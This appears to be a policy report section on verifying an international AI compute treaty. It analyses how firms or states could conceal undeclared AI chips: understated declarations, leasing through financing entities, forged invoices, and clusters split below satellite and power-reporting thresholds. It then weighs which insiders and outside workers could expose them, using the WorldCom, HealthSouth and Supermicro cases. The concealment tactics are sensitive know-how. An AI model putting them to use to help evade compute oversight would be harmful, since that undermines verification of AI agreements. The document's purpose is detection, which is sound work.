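The depreciation schedule spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life. If that life is five years, 100,000 chips would add about $625 million to the company's annual expenses, while 60,000 chips would add only about $375 million. A financial analyst who knew the declared number could notice the extra $250 million, unless the schedule combined the chips with other equipment.

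A company might leave its undeclared chips out of the maintenance contract to keep the contractor from learning how many there are. Its operations manager would then have thousands of working servers that no one outside the company may repair. Nvidia argues that smuggled servers often don't last long because they get no official support or software updates (Jacobs, *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*).

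Insurance creates a similar dilemma. If the company tells its insurer about only 60,000 chips, it could lose $1.25 billion of uninsured equipment in a fire. If it insures every chip it owns, the risk manager and the insurer both have a figure that contradicts the declaration.

A cloud commitment is a promise to buy a minimum amount of computing from another company. The cloud provider owns the chips and keeps billing records of what the customer used, so the declaration form has to specify which of the two companies reports the chips.

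The register and the depreciation schedule are the easiest of the ten records to falsify because they exist only inside the company. For each of the other eight, a supplier, insurer, landlord, cloud provider or utility has a copy or a matching record. To make all ten records support a false declaration, a company would have to deceive those outsiders or get their help.

### Declaring 60,000 chips out of 100,000

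The electricity bill is a useful check because the utility measures consumption without relying on the company's count of chips. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs 1.3 kW. This is slightly above the 1.2 kW implied by the figure from Scher and Thiergart used earlier. The declared chips then account for

60,000 × 1.3 kW = 78 MW.

The bill shows 130 MW, which leaves

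130 MW − 78 MW = 52 MW, and 52 MW ÷ 1.3 kW = 40,000 chips.

Electricity bills show energy use as well as power. If the chips ran continuously for a 30-day month, the company would pay for about 94 GWh, of which the declared chips would account for 56 GWh.

The calculation is simple, but the numbers belong to different people.

| Number | Who has it | What they would not normally know |
|---|---|---|
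| 60,000 chips declared | Compliance officer | The total in the register, if someone changed it before passing it on; the power on the bill |
| 100,000 chips in the register | Fixed-asset accountant | The number declared |
| 12,500 servers paid for | Accounts-payable clerk for equipment | The number declared, and whether all the servers are in use |
| 130 MW on the bill | Accounts-payable clerk for utilities | What uses the power |
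| 1.3 kW per chip | Data-center engineer | The number declared |

Companies routinely have different people order goods, record them and pay for them, because an employee who did all three could steal. A company violating the treaty therefore doesn't have to set up this separation, which also makes its fraud harder for employees to see.

The inspectorate already has the declaration, so it needs only one of the other figures. It could instead let the accountant check the declaration in an interview, for which Baker and colleagues suggest a computer that representatives of both sides supervise without seeing the screen. The inspectorate then would not learn the contents of a confidential declaration, and the company would not see which page made the accountant stop.

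An unexplained 52 MW is a reason to ask questions, but the company may have good answers. If the site also runs 20 MW of ordinary servers, the gap shrinks to 32 MW, or about 25,000 chips. The company might also claim that its chips need more power than the inspectorate assumes. But 60,000 chips would have to use 2.2 kW each to account for all the power on the bill, and the procurement officer, who knows which model the company bought, can check whether it uses that much. Baker and colleagues propose sanity checks for explanations that are possible but odd. For example, they would be suspicious of a major AI company that claimed to use $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations.

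A bill that matches the declaration is weaker evidence. If the company supplied the other 52 MW from its own gas turbines, the utility would bill it for exactly 78 MW, but the clerk who pays for the gas would have evidence of the rest. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. Chips kept in boxes as a reserve use no electricity, so only the purchasing, asset and insurance records would reveal them.

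### How WorldCom's internal auditors found false assets

At WorldCom, an American telephone company, internal auditors uncovered billions of dollars in false assets in 2002 by comparing records that should have agreed. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) reconstructed the episode for the company's board. Over five quarters, WorldCom had recorded $3.852 billion of the everyday cost of carrying calls and data as spending on assets. This raised its reported profit, because a company can spread the cost of an asset over several years.

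The auditors nearly found the entries in December 2001, during a routine audit of capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets). The group that compiled the figures supplied a chart attributing $2.3 billion to "Corporate", when the division that ran the company's entire network had spent only $2.9 billion. An audit manager asked what the corporate projects were. Someone soon revised the chart to show $204 million, and the published audit gave $174 million, with a footnote about the exclusion of certain items. The auditors did not pursue this because they were studying how staff spent money in the field, not checking the financial statements.

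They returned to it the following May. On the 29th they asked a manager why several internal reports on capital spending disagreed, and he attributed part of the difference to "prepaid capacity", a term they apparently had not heard before. The gap between the cash figures and the accounting figures was about $3 billion. One auditor, Gene Morse, got access to the system where accountants enter transactions and quickly found an entry, because it was a very large, round number.

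On 17 June WorldCom's head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, and a colleague asked the accountant who had made one of the entries what it was for. She said she did not know. Her director said the same and sent them to the controller, the company's chief accountant, who admitted that he had no documents to support the entries and would not create any. WorldCom told the public on 25 June, less than four weeks after the auditors first heard of prepaid capacity.

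Many accountants had known much earlier. In August 2001, when outside auditors were about to examine the account that held $544 million of the false spending, the head of the property accounting group divided the amount among ten nonexistent fiber-optic assets, recording exactly $54.4 million for each. By the end of that year, employees in two groups were refusing to make the entries or allocate them to particular assets. They told Beresford and colleagues that they had nowhere to complain, because their own managers were requesting the entries and internal audit reported partly to the finance chief who had ordered them.

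In interviews, two managers who had followed the entries for months told the auditors much less than they knew, and neither offered the schedules their groups used to track the entries. One of them did give the auditors a term to search for. An inspectorate should expect similarly incomplete answers and should request access to the accounting system when it requests interviews.

People outside WorldCom's accounts department also noticed discrepancies. The executive responsible for the network saw that the company was publicly reporting more capital spending than his division, which did most of it, had recorded. Sales representatives from Nortel, an equipment maker, asked why they were not getting a fair share of the reported spending.

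### What the inspectorate would have to reverse

WorldCom recorded assets it did not have, so the auditors could ask for the document behind an entry and discover that there wasn't one. A company that declares only 60,000 of its 100,000 chips has documents for the other 40,000 but leaves those chips out of its declaration.

Inspectors would therefore learn little by searching the data center for the serial numbers in the declaration. They could find all 60,000 declared chips and still know nothing about the other 40,000. They have to start from a record that the company did not prepare for them, such as the supplier's sales list, and check whether each chip on it appears in the declaration. Scher and Thiergart propose that firms document each transfer of chips and other components along the supply chain. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors verify the location and owner of random samples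 of chips.

If the supplier's list is complete, a small sample is enough. Each randomly chosen chip has a 60% chance of being among those declared, so the chance that ten chips all are is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%.

An inspector who drew ten serial numbers from the supplier's list would find at least one undeclared chip more than 99% of the time. This check works even if the supplier's clerk who keeps the list suspects nothing and no one at the AI company speaks up. If the company had hidden only 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, ten draws would find a hidden chip less than 10% of the time, and the inspector would need about 300 draws to find one 95% of the time.

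Nortel's experience suggests that suppliers could also spot false declarations. Its sales staff knew what they had sold and could compare that with a figure WorldCom published. If chip declarations were public, a salesperson whose firm had sold the company 100,000 chips would see that a declaration of 60,000 was false, unless the company had since sold or scrapped the rest. The salesperson could not make that comparison if declarations were confidential.

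### Chips that appear in another company's accounts

A developer can also make a misleading declaration without falsifying any records, by having a separate company own some of its chips. Suppose the developer owns 60,000 chips and leases another 40,000 from a company created to finance them. If the form covers only chips the developer owns, the developer can correctly declare 60,000 even though it has 100,000 available.

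Such arrangements are common enough that they would not make staff suspicious. In October 2025 Meta announced that a joint venture would own its Hyperion data-center campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, hold 80% of the venture, and Meta, which leases the site, holds 20%. Nothing about the arrangement suggests concealment. But Meta and the joint venture keep separate books on the same campus, and an accountant at either could reasonably assume that the other firm reports to an inspectorate.

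The same division would weaken the evidence of most witnesses in the reference case. The developer's fixed-asset accountant would find 60,000 chips in the register, matching the declaration. The clerk who pays the rent would see only a monthly sum. The financing company's accountant would know of 40,000 chips but not who decides what they compute. At a leased site, the landlord may pay the electricity bill and charge the tenant a fixed price, so nobody at the developer sees how much power the site uses.

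The best witnesses would be the lawyers and treasury staff who set up the arrangement. Accounting rules require a company to decide whether it controls such an entity and must therefore include it in its own accounts. The memo explaining that decision may describe who really directs the chips, and its author knows the facts and has a document to prove them. An agreement could reduce the need for the memo by requiring each company to declare the chips it owns, leases or controls, and to name any other firm that reports the same ones. Inspectors could then remove the duplicates, and a lawyer who left out the financing company would know the declaration was false.

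### Secret state budgets

If a government owns the chips, there may be no commercial accounts to compare. The government can buy them from a classified budget, with a cleared official paying the invoice. The 40,000 hidden chips would cost about $1.25 billion, which a major power could conceal in an intelligence or defense budget of tens of billions of dollars. The official would know how many were bought, but would be used to keeping such purchases secret and might think the missing declaration was normal.

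State ownership also undermines one of the checks in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. International verifiers would conduct limited interviews, mainly to spot-check what domestic authorities report. If the state itself is cheating, those authorities may have written the false report and could choose interviewees who will confirm it.

A government has less control over outsiders' records when it buys abroad. A foreign chipmaker still has a list of serial numbers, though the buyer named on it may be a front company. A state that makes its own chips and generates its own power can keep both sets of records secret. Finance staff are then of little use as witnesses unless one of them defects or an intelligence service reads the files.

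### Forged papers

Baker and colleagues classify financial audits as a supplementary method because a company could forge the documents. They add that forgery is harder where staff can report it, for instance through a whistleblower program. This is plausible, since somebody has to make the forgery and colleagues may remember the original. Two cases show how well this argument might apply in practice.

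HealthSouth, an American operator of clinics and hospitals, inflated its earnings for years and matched the false income with false assets. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* against five employees alleges that in the second quarter of 2002 the company overstated its property and equipment by about $1 billion, a third of the total it reported. Accounting staff allegedly knew that the outside auditors questioned additions at a facility only above a certain size, and kept each false addition below it. When the auditors did question an entry, the manager responsible for fixed assets allegedly found another facility's invoice for a similar amount, altered it and handed it over.

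The auditors would have caught the altered invoice if they had asked the supplier for its copy. An inspectorate could easily do the same, and the check is easier with chips because each has a serial number. An invoice borrowed from another site would list chips that already appear in that site's register. If inspectors ignored discrepancies below a fixed size, a company could still use HealthSouth's other method by spreading its undeclared chips across many small sites.

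HealthSouth gives less reason to expect staff to report forgery. The scheme needed help from people throughout the accounts department, and the SEC alleges that several knew the entries were improper, yet it lasted from shortly after the company's stock market listing in 1986 until 2002. Those employees had no inspectorate they could meet in private, as Baker and colleagues envisage. The case supports their claim that forgery creates witnesses, but it gives no evidence that a reporting channel would have led them to speak.

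In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with smuggling AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports allegations that the company fabricated documents and kept thousands of empty server cases to show inspectors, and that workers used hair dryers to loosen serial-number stickers from real servers and move them to the empty cases. An inspector who compared the stickers with the paperwork would have found that they matched. The numbers stored electronically inside the chips would be harder to move, so an inspector should read those too.

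This deception required many people. A security camera recorded workers moving the stickers, and Taiwan later indicted nine people who had allegedly helped forge export documents, reportedly including an Nvidia manager, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* reports that a consultant to the server maker Supermicro has pleaded guilty in the American case. But having many accomplices evidently did not end the scheme quickly, since the alleged sales began in 2024 and came to about $2.5 billion before the charges, twice the price of the 40,000 hidden chips.

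A company that falsifies only its declaration needs one or two accomplices, but any honest accountant who reads the declaration can contradict it. If the company also falsifies the register, the invoices and the insurance policy, the records will agree, but a dozen or more people inside and outside the company will have helped. If inspectors read only the declaration, the company has no reason to take the greater risk of forging the other records. Inspectors should therefore ask for those records at unpredictable times, even if they expect to find nothing wrong in them.

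### Compliance officers, lawyers and those who sign

Compliance officers may see only the figures that others supply, which can leave them unable to tell whether a declaration is false. At HealthSouth, Diana Henze, an assistant controller, complained in about November 1999 about suspicious accounting entries. Kelly Cullison, who worked in compliance, ran the computer searches that Henze suggested and found large sums. Cullison told a congressional hearing that she could not get the supporting documents and so could not tell whether the entries were legitimate (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth*, 2004). She passed the complaint to her supervisor, an executive vice president. The subcommittee's chairman said that the executive in charge had the case closed and that no paperwork from any investigation existed.

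Similarly, the company's chief auditor, Teresa Sanders, could examine the accounts of about 2,000 local facilities but not those of the head office, where staff were changing the figures. She had heard rumors that people were "playing with the books" but had no way to test them. An AI company could do the same by letting its auditors count the chips at every site but showing the declared total only to head office staff. Under an agreement, compliance officers should be able to open the register and the invoices themselves, and should tell the inspectorate if anyone refuses them access.

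Executives and officials who order a false declaration pass all four tests, but they also have the most to lose. HealthSouth had five chief financial officers over more than 15 years, and all of them later pleaded guilty to federal offenses. So the fraud continued through each change of finance chief, even though each change added another person who knew about it.

After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, American law began to require senior officers to certify their company's accounts. This may have helped to end the fraud at HealthSouth. The chairman reported at the hearing that the requirement had apparently led one or more of the company's finance chiefs to go to the Justice Department instead of signing. But the SEC alleged, in a statement that Mondo Visione reprinted, that HealthSouth's chief executive certified accounts when he knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that they were false.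 He maintained that he was innocent.

For a declaration of chips, a senior executive's signature is probably less useful than signatures from the staff who supply the figures. An agreement could adapt the employee statements that Scher proposes, so that each of these staff signs for their figure after seeing how the final declaration uses it. The accountant who had reported 100,000 chips would then have to sign a declaration of 60,000, refuse, or ask why the number had changed. To avoid this, the company would have to falsify the register or bring the accountant into the plan.

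Managers ask lawyers in advance which chips the company has to report, so lawyers can learn of a false declaration before it is filed. If a manager emails to ask whether the company can omit a leased site, the email is evidence of what the manager knew and when. Lawyers have a professional duty to keep such advice confidential. In the United States, confidentiality does not protect advice a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud, so a lawyer's freedom to tell the inspectorate would depend on whether national law made a false declaration a crime.

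## Hidden clusters: what chip shippers, builders and utility workers can see

If a company hides an entire cluster, there is no declaration for its accountants to contradict, and it can staff the site with people it trusts. But it still has to buy the chips, transport them, and find a building with enough power and cooling, and workers at other firms are usually involved. Some of these workers handle equipment that only an AI cluster uses, while others see only a large building that needs a lot of electricity.

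### How many chips are unaccounted for

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined which checks on an AI agreement would stop working as the compute needed for a violation fell. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first. To show how much could be hidden, they use figures from Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates of who owns the world's AI hardware. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips, 15.7 million had a known corporate owner, Chinese customers owned 1.12 million, and other buyers, some of them known, owned 3.36 million. Epoch had located the facilities that held 15% of the total.

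The 20.2 million figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimated who owns the 15.7 million rather than tracing chips to their owners. According to its *Methodology* for the ownership figures, it estimates total sales and divides them among buyers, using Nvidia's statements about its revenue, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* attributes 71% of the total to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, but an inspector who knows which company owns a chip still doesn't know which building it is in.

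The remaining 4.5 million chips are not missing either. Epoch treats Chinese customers as a single group because it has not yet divided them by company, and its charts place Tesla under "Other" even though it has a confident estimate of Tesla's holdings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit rules out very little, since it is ten times the size of the reference case.

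Epoch AI has since located much more of the hardware. Its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Its *Methodology* for the database put the share at 45% by 6 November, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Most of the sites are in the United States, and the database concentrates on large ones that opened in 2024 or later. The sites Epoch has not located therefore probably include many that are small, old or outside the United States and that nobody has tried to hide.

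Chips can also be out of sight because nobody has installed them yet. In Epoch's reference scenario, chips start running three months after they are sold, so about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The other four million would have been in assembly plants, warehouses and unfinished data centers. If a company diverted 100,000 H100-equivalents to a hidden site, that would equal 2.5% of the number legitimately waiting to be put into use.

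### From the chip sale to the running cluster

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. For this reason, among others, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers. Staff at these firms can count chips reliably, but they often know only the next buyer. Nvidia, for example, sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so its sales records may end with a company that will never run the chips.

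The table follows the chips from there. Its entries describe common practice, and a company that wanted secrecy could combine several of the jobs.

| Stage | Outside workers | What they handle | What it tells them about the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Sales staff at a chipmaker or distributor | Orders with the model, quantity and buyer | That it will contain AI chips, but often not where it is |
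| Server assembly | Assembly and test technicians | Chips, serial numbers, test results | The same, plus perhaps a delivery address |
| Freight and customs | Freight forwarder, customs broker, drivers | Crates, and papers stating contents, value, weight and address | That it will contain AI chips, if the papers are honest |
| Construction | Engineers, electricians, builders | Drawings, cables, switchgear | At first only that it is a large building, later that it is a data center |
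| Grid connection | Utility planner, substation crew | A request for a number of megawatts by a certain date | That it is a large user of electricity |
| Private generation | Turbine installers, gas company | Turbines, fuel contracts, pipes | The same |
| Cooling | Chiller suppliers, pipefitters | Expected heat, pipe layouts | That it is probably a data center |
| Installation | Crews who mount servers and lay cables | Labeled servers, network equipment | That it is an AI cluster, and roughly how large |
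| Maintenance | Repair contractors | Failed parts and their replacements | That it is an AI cluster in use |

Installers and honest freight workers are the most useful of these witnesses because they know both what the equipment is and where it went. Assemblers can identify the chips, but if they ship them to a distributor's warehouse, they may not know where the chips end up. Utility planners know exactly where a site is but rely on the customer to tell them what it will contain.

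Freight workers may recognize the chips even if the shipping papers are vague. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg and, at the price used earlier, contains $250,000 of computing equipment, or roughly $1,900 per kilogram. A forwarder who sees "computer parts" declared at that value has reason to look more closely. The sender could declare a much lower value, but customs officers can compare it with market prices, and someone who opens the crate may find the maker's label.

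Electricians can recognize an AI hall from the size of its cables. A rack of ordinary servers typically draws around 10 kW. Four H100 servers in one rack draw about 40 kW, and racks of newer chips can draw far more. An electrician who knows these figures can also estimate the cluster's capacity by counting the racks. A hall with 300 racks of four H100 servers would hold 9,600 chips. Builders who pour the floor months earlier have much less evidence, since a factory may also need a strong floor and a large power supply.

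Baker and colleagues point out that a company could hide undeclared chips in a concealed part of a known data center. A hall with 5,000 chips would add only 5% to the power demand of a site with 100,000, and satellite images would show a building that the inspectorate already knew about. But the electricians who wired the hall would know about it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, inspects facilities during construction to check that they match their declared designs. Baker and colleagues suggest similar inspections for data centers. An inspector could then ask an electrician to mark on the declared floor plan every hall they had wired, and the electrician could reveal the extra one without knowing that the company had left it out.

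### What satellites can and cannot find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may fail below that. The main reason is that a 10 MW site needs an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square meters. That combination is rare, since only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

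At 1 MW, a data center can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 100 kW, a cluster fits in a 12-meter container with the kind of air-conditioning units that 43% of American commercial buildings have. Pictures from aircraft can be sharper than those from satellites, but they too show only the outside, and a state can refuse overflights.

The evidence for 10 MW as the limit is thin. It comes mainly from software by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the software might be able to find sites in that range. If the company in the reference case split its chips among 20 sites, each would fall in that range, drawing about 6 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they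 rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A site of 10 MW can also hold more compute each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 103,000 H100-equivalents and 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, and 1.74 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. That works out as

103,000 ÷ 200 MW ≈ 515 H100-equivalents per megawatt in 2023, and

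1,743,000 ÷ 1,900 MW ≈ 917 per megawatt in 2025.

At those averages, a 10 MW site would have held about 5,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and about 9,000 in 2025. The estimates are uncertain, and Epoch partly derived the chip numbers from the power figures. But if newer chips continue to do more work per watt, a site just small enough to escape detection by satellite will be able to train a larger model.

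Electricity demand becomes less informative at about the same scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could conceivably check that many sites. But Pilz and Heim put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, and the United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial customers, many of which could draw a steady 0.1 MW for refrigeration or telephone equipment.

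None of this accounts for deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think that when a company or state tries to hide a site, nobody can confidently rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider 100,000 difficult to hide. They suggest whistleblower programs as one way to supplement physical detection. But they observe that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so sites too small for satellites to detect may also have fewer witnesses.

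### Whether witnesses fill the gap or shrink with the site

The next table estimates how much work a hidden cluster of each size would require from outsiders. The estimates assume H100s in eight-chip servers, 24 servers to a truck, and a crew of four who can install ten servers a day. The truck and crew figures are illustrative. The fault rate comes from scaling the interruption rate Meta recorded, and the training times assume 40% utilization.

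| H100-equivalents | Power | Truckloads of servers | Days' work for one installation crew | Interruptions | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | 521 | 1,250 | 47 a day | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 53 | 125 | 5 a day | 3 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 6 | 13 | One every two days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1 | 2 | One every three weeks | 289 days | 79 years |

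For a single site, the number of witnesses shrinks quickly. To install 100,000 chips within 90 days, the company would need 14 crews of four. If each of those 56 people recognized the violation and had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 43%. One crew could install 1,000 chips in under three weeks, and the chance of a report would be about 4%. The company could easily have four of its own employees do that work instead, and it could also collect the servers in its own trucks.

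Whether a small hidden cluster matters depends on the agreement's limits. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 chips could exceed within a month at a site that satellites would probably miss and hardly any outsider would visit. Human witnesses would be of little help in detecting that violation. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same chips would need eight years. To exceed that cap within months, a company would need tens of thousands of chips, at one large site or many small ones.

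Splitting the cluster makes each site harder to see but doesn't reduce the total work. If the company puts 5,000 chips at each of 20 sites, every site receives about 27 truckloads and keeps one crew busy for about 63 working days. If the company hires a separate crew for each site, 80 people install the servers instead of 56, and under the same assumptions the chance of at least one report rises to about 55%. To limit the number of witnesses, the company could send one trusted crew to all 20 sites in turn, but the crew would need 1,250 working days, or about five years.

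A report about one of the 20 sites would reveal only a twentieth of the cluster, but it would give inspectors serial numbers and supplier names that could lead them to other sites. The sites would also have to exchange data to train one model. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a cluster in a single building sends little data outside, and its operator can disguise or eliminate that traffic. But a telephone company's engineer might wonder why 20 supposed warehouses in different towns had ordered high-capacity lines to one another. Training methods that need less communication would make the order less conspicuous.

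Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblower programs and chip tracking could remain effective even if a developer split its work among relatively small clusters. This is plausible if the violation is large in total, because a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips have many builders and repairers. It is also consistent with Koopmanschap and Barten's point about small facilities, since one such cluster has few of these workers. But the percentages above are probably much too high in both cases, because they assume that every installer can recognize a violation.

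### An electrician, a freight forwarder and a utility planner

Outsiders' biggest problem is usually not knowing whether anyone has declared the site. Suppose the company in the reference case puts all 100,000 chips in one new building and declares nothing. It could hardly describe a building that needs about 120 MW as a warehouse. Its simplest cover would be to tell the contractors they were working on an AI data center and let them assume it was lawful.

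| Worker | Access | Understanding | Baseline | Evidence | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | To the halls they wire | That it is a data center, and probably for AI | No | Drawings, dates, number of racks | The owner has declared the site under another company's name |
| Freight forwarder | To the shipments they arrange | Yes, if the papers name the chips or the value gives them away | No | Shipping papers, delivery address, sometimes serial numbers | The address belongs to a firm that will test the servers and send them on |
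| Utility planner | To the request for power | That it is a very large, steady user | No | The dated application and load forecast | It is a cloud data center or a cryptocurrency mine |

An electrician would find secrecy normal, because developers of data centers often use code names and require contractors to sign confidentiality agreements. An unnamed customer is therefore no sign of a violation. An electrician who asked about the inspectorate might hear that the lawyers deal with it. That would be true at most sites, and the electrician could not check whether it was true at this one.

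A freight forwarder would probably see only part of the cluster. If the company divided 521 truckloads among five forwarders, each would handle about 20,000 chips, still too many for an ordinary office purchase. But AI companies buy servers in such quantities, and forwarders often deliver them to intermediaries. With around four million H100-equivalents sold but not yet operating, delivery to an address that isn't a data center would not surprise anyone in the business.

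The utility planner sees the site's total power, because an application for a grid connection has to state it. The planner might also need to know whether demand will be steady or vary over the day, but that wouldn't identify an AI cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American government figures that show 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. An American planner would have good reason to think a 120 MW site was another mine. The company could also avoid the planner by generating its own power. The gas supplier and the turbine installer would then know the approximate demand, but they would be even less likely to ask what it was for.

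All three workers fail the baseline test. An inspectorate could fix this by letting anyone enter an address and learn whether the site there is declared. Governments might object that a list of AI data centers would show an enemy what to target. Baker and colleagues mention this risk but note that it did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. A service that checked one address at a time would reveal less than a published list, though a patient user could still test many addresses.

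Such a service would work for freight forwarders only if the agreement also required every firm that stores or assembles AI servers to register. Otherwise, a forwarder who checked every delivery would often get the answer "not declared" for lawful shipments and would soon stop checking. If all those firms were registered, an unregistered address would be unusual enough to report.

If the agreement required utilities to report every new connection above 10 MW, the utility planner would not have to look anything up. The inspectorate could compare the reported addresses with the declared sites and ask what each remaining customer was doing. It would find smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, most of which it could confirm from public records or a visit. This would catch the reference cluster if it were at one site, but not if it were split across 20 sites of about 6 MW each. Lowering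 the reporting limit to 5 MW would cover those sites, but inspectors would have more innocent customers to check, and the company could respond by using 40 sites.

### What chip smuggling shows about logistics workers

American export controls already forbid the sale of many advanced chips to China, so smuggling gives some idea of how well logistics workers detect illicit shipments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist, with significant uncertainty, that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China illegally in 2024. An A100 has about a third of an H100's capacity, so the smuggled chips had at least about a third of the reference cluster's capacity and may have matched it.

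At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers that people had to pack, carry and install. Epoch found that reports of smuggling continued through 2025, with shipments of at least tens of thousands of chips. We can't tell how many handlers noticed something wrong, or how many told the authorities. But researchers can still estimate the total only very roughly, and the trade evidently continued, so handlers' reports cannot have been common or effective enough to stop it.

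The Supermicro case described earlier suggests why a freight worker might notice nothing. On the first leg, to Southeast Asia, a forwarder's papers could have correctly described the goods, the quantity and the delivery address, because the alleged swap of serial-number stickers happened only after delivery.

The warehouse workers who moved the stickers had much better evidence than the forwarder. Even someone with no part in the scheme might have noticed that the cases were too light, because they were empty and a real server weighs 130 kg. Whoever carried the real servers onward would have seen them leave their supposed final destination. An inspectorate that suspects a hidden cluster should therefore question people at intermediate warehouses before questioning airlines and shipping companies. The first forwarder could still confirm how many servers arrived and when.

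The case also shows the limits of comparing hidden clusters to smuggling. A sale to China can be illegal wherever in the country the chips end up, so to recognize a violation, a handler needs to know only the product, the true destination and the export rules. A hidden cluster may be in the same country as the chip distributor, in which case customs officers would never see the shipments, and every shipment may comply with trade law. A driver who delivers to an undeclared site would have even less reason to be suspicious than one who helps a smuggler.

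Evidence about whistleblowers also gives little reason to expect reports from people who see only one stage. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that at least 27 of its 30 whistleblowers worked for the organization responsible, and at least 27 knew the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing. Neither of the two who were certainly outsiders was a supplier who happened to handle one suspicious item. Harry Markopolos analyzed Bernard Madoff's investment fund, and Erin Brockovich investigated polluted water in California.

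Beri and Baker drew their sample from lists of notable whistleblowers, which favors famous and successful cases. A shipping clerk whose phone call led to the seizure of one crate would probably not appear on such a list. ACFE's fraud study did not select cases for fame, and some of its tips came from vendors. But a vendor is often well placed to notice fraud, for example when a customer's employee asks for a bribe. Outside workers at a hidden cluster are paid on time for ordinary work, so they may see no such sign of wrongdoing.

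Rewards might give them a reason to look more closely. Beri and Baker propose an American whistleblower office for AI that could, among other things, bring chip smuggling cases to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. They recommend paying informants a share of the penalty, perhaps the 10% to 30% that American financial regulators pay. If a forwarder's tip exposed a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips, worth about $156 million, and the penalty equaled their value, the reward would be between $16 million and $47 million. That should be enough to persuade many forwarders to check an address.

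Such a reward depends on someone collecting the penalty. If a state owned the hidden cluster, an international inspectorate might be unable to fine it. The parties would then have to finance a reward fund in advance, and would probably want proof before any informant was paid. The inspectorate could require informants to supply an address and a date or serial number, which forwarders and installers usually have. That would also discourage people from reporting buildings just because they are large and fenced.

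### Whether concealment creates more witnesses

Baker and colleagues argue that evading one method of detection can expose a violator to another. Their example is a data center built underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience with such projects, so the violator might have to hire one of them, and its employees could report the work. Baker and colleagues expect a violator to foresee this and choose a more common form of concealment, such as an underground site or a building that looks like something else. They think even these would probably cost more and involve more accomplices than building openly.

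The argument is convincing for large sites. A company that wants to put 100,000 chips underground has to excavate halls, remove the rock and get rid of more than 100 MW of heat. It needs tunnelers, electricians and specialists to hide the cooling. A crew that buries cooling equipment at great expense has more reason to ask questions than one that installs it on a roof. Koopmanschap and Barten note that sensors near a suspected site may also pick up vibrations from its fans and compressors, though these sensors are better for confirming a suspicion than for finding a site, and the operator could dampen the vibrations.

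The argument is weaker for small sites because they need less concealment. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel, so the company can rent an ordinary building and hire nobody to disguise it. It can hide a large cluster from satellites by splitting it into small ones instead of digging a tunnel. The additional landlords and installers would be potential witnesses, but they would have less reason to be suspicious than a tunneling crew because the work and the sites would be ordinary.

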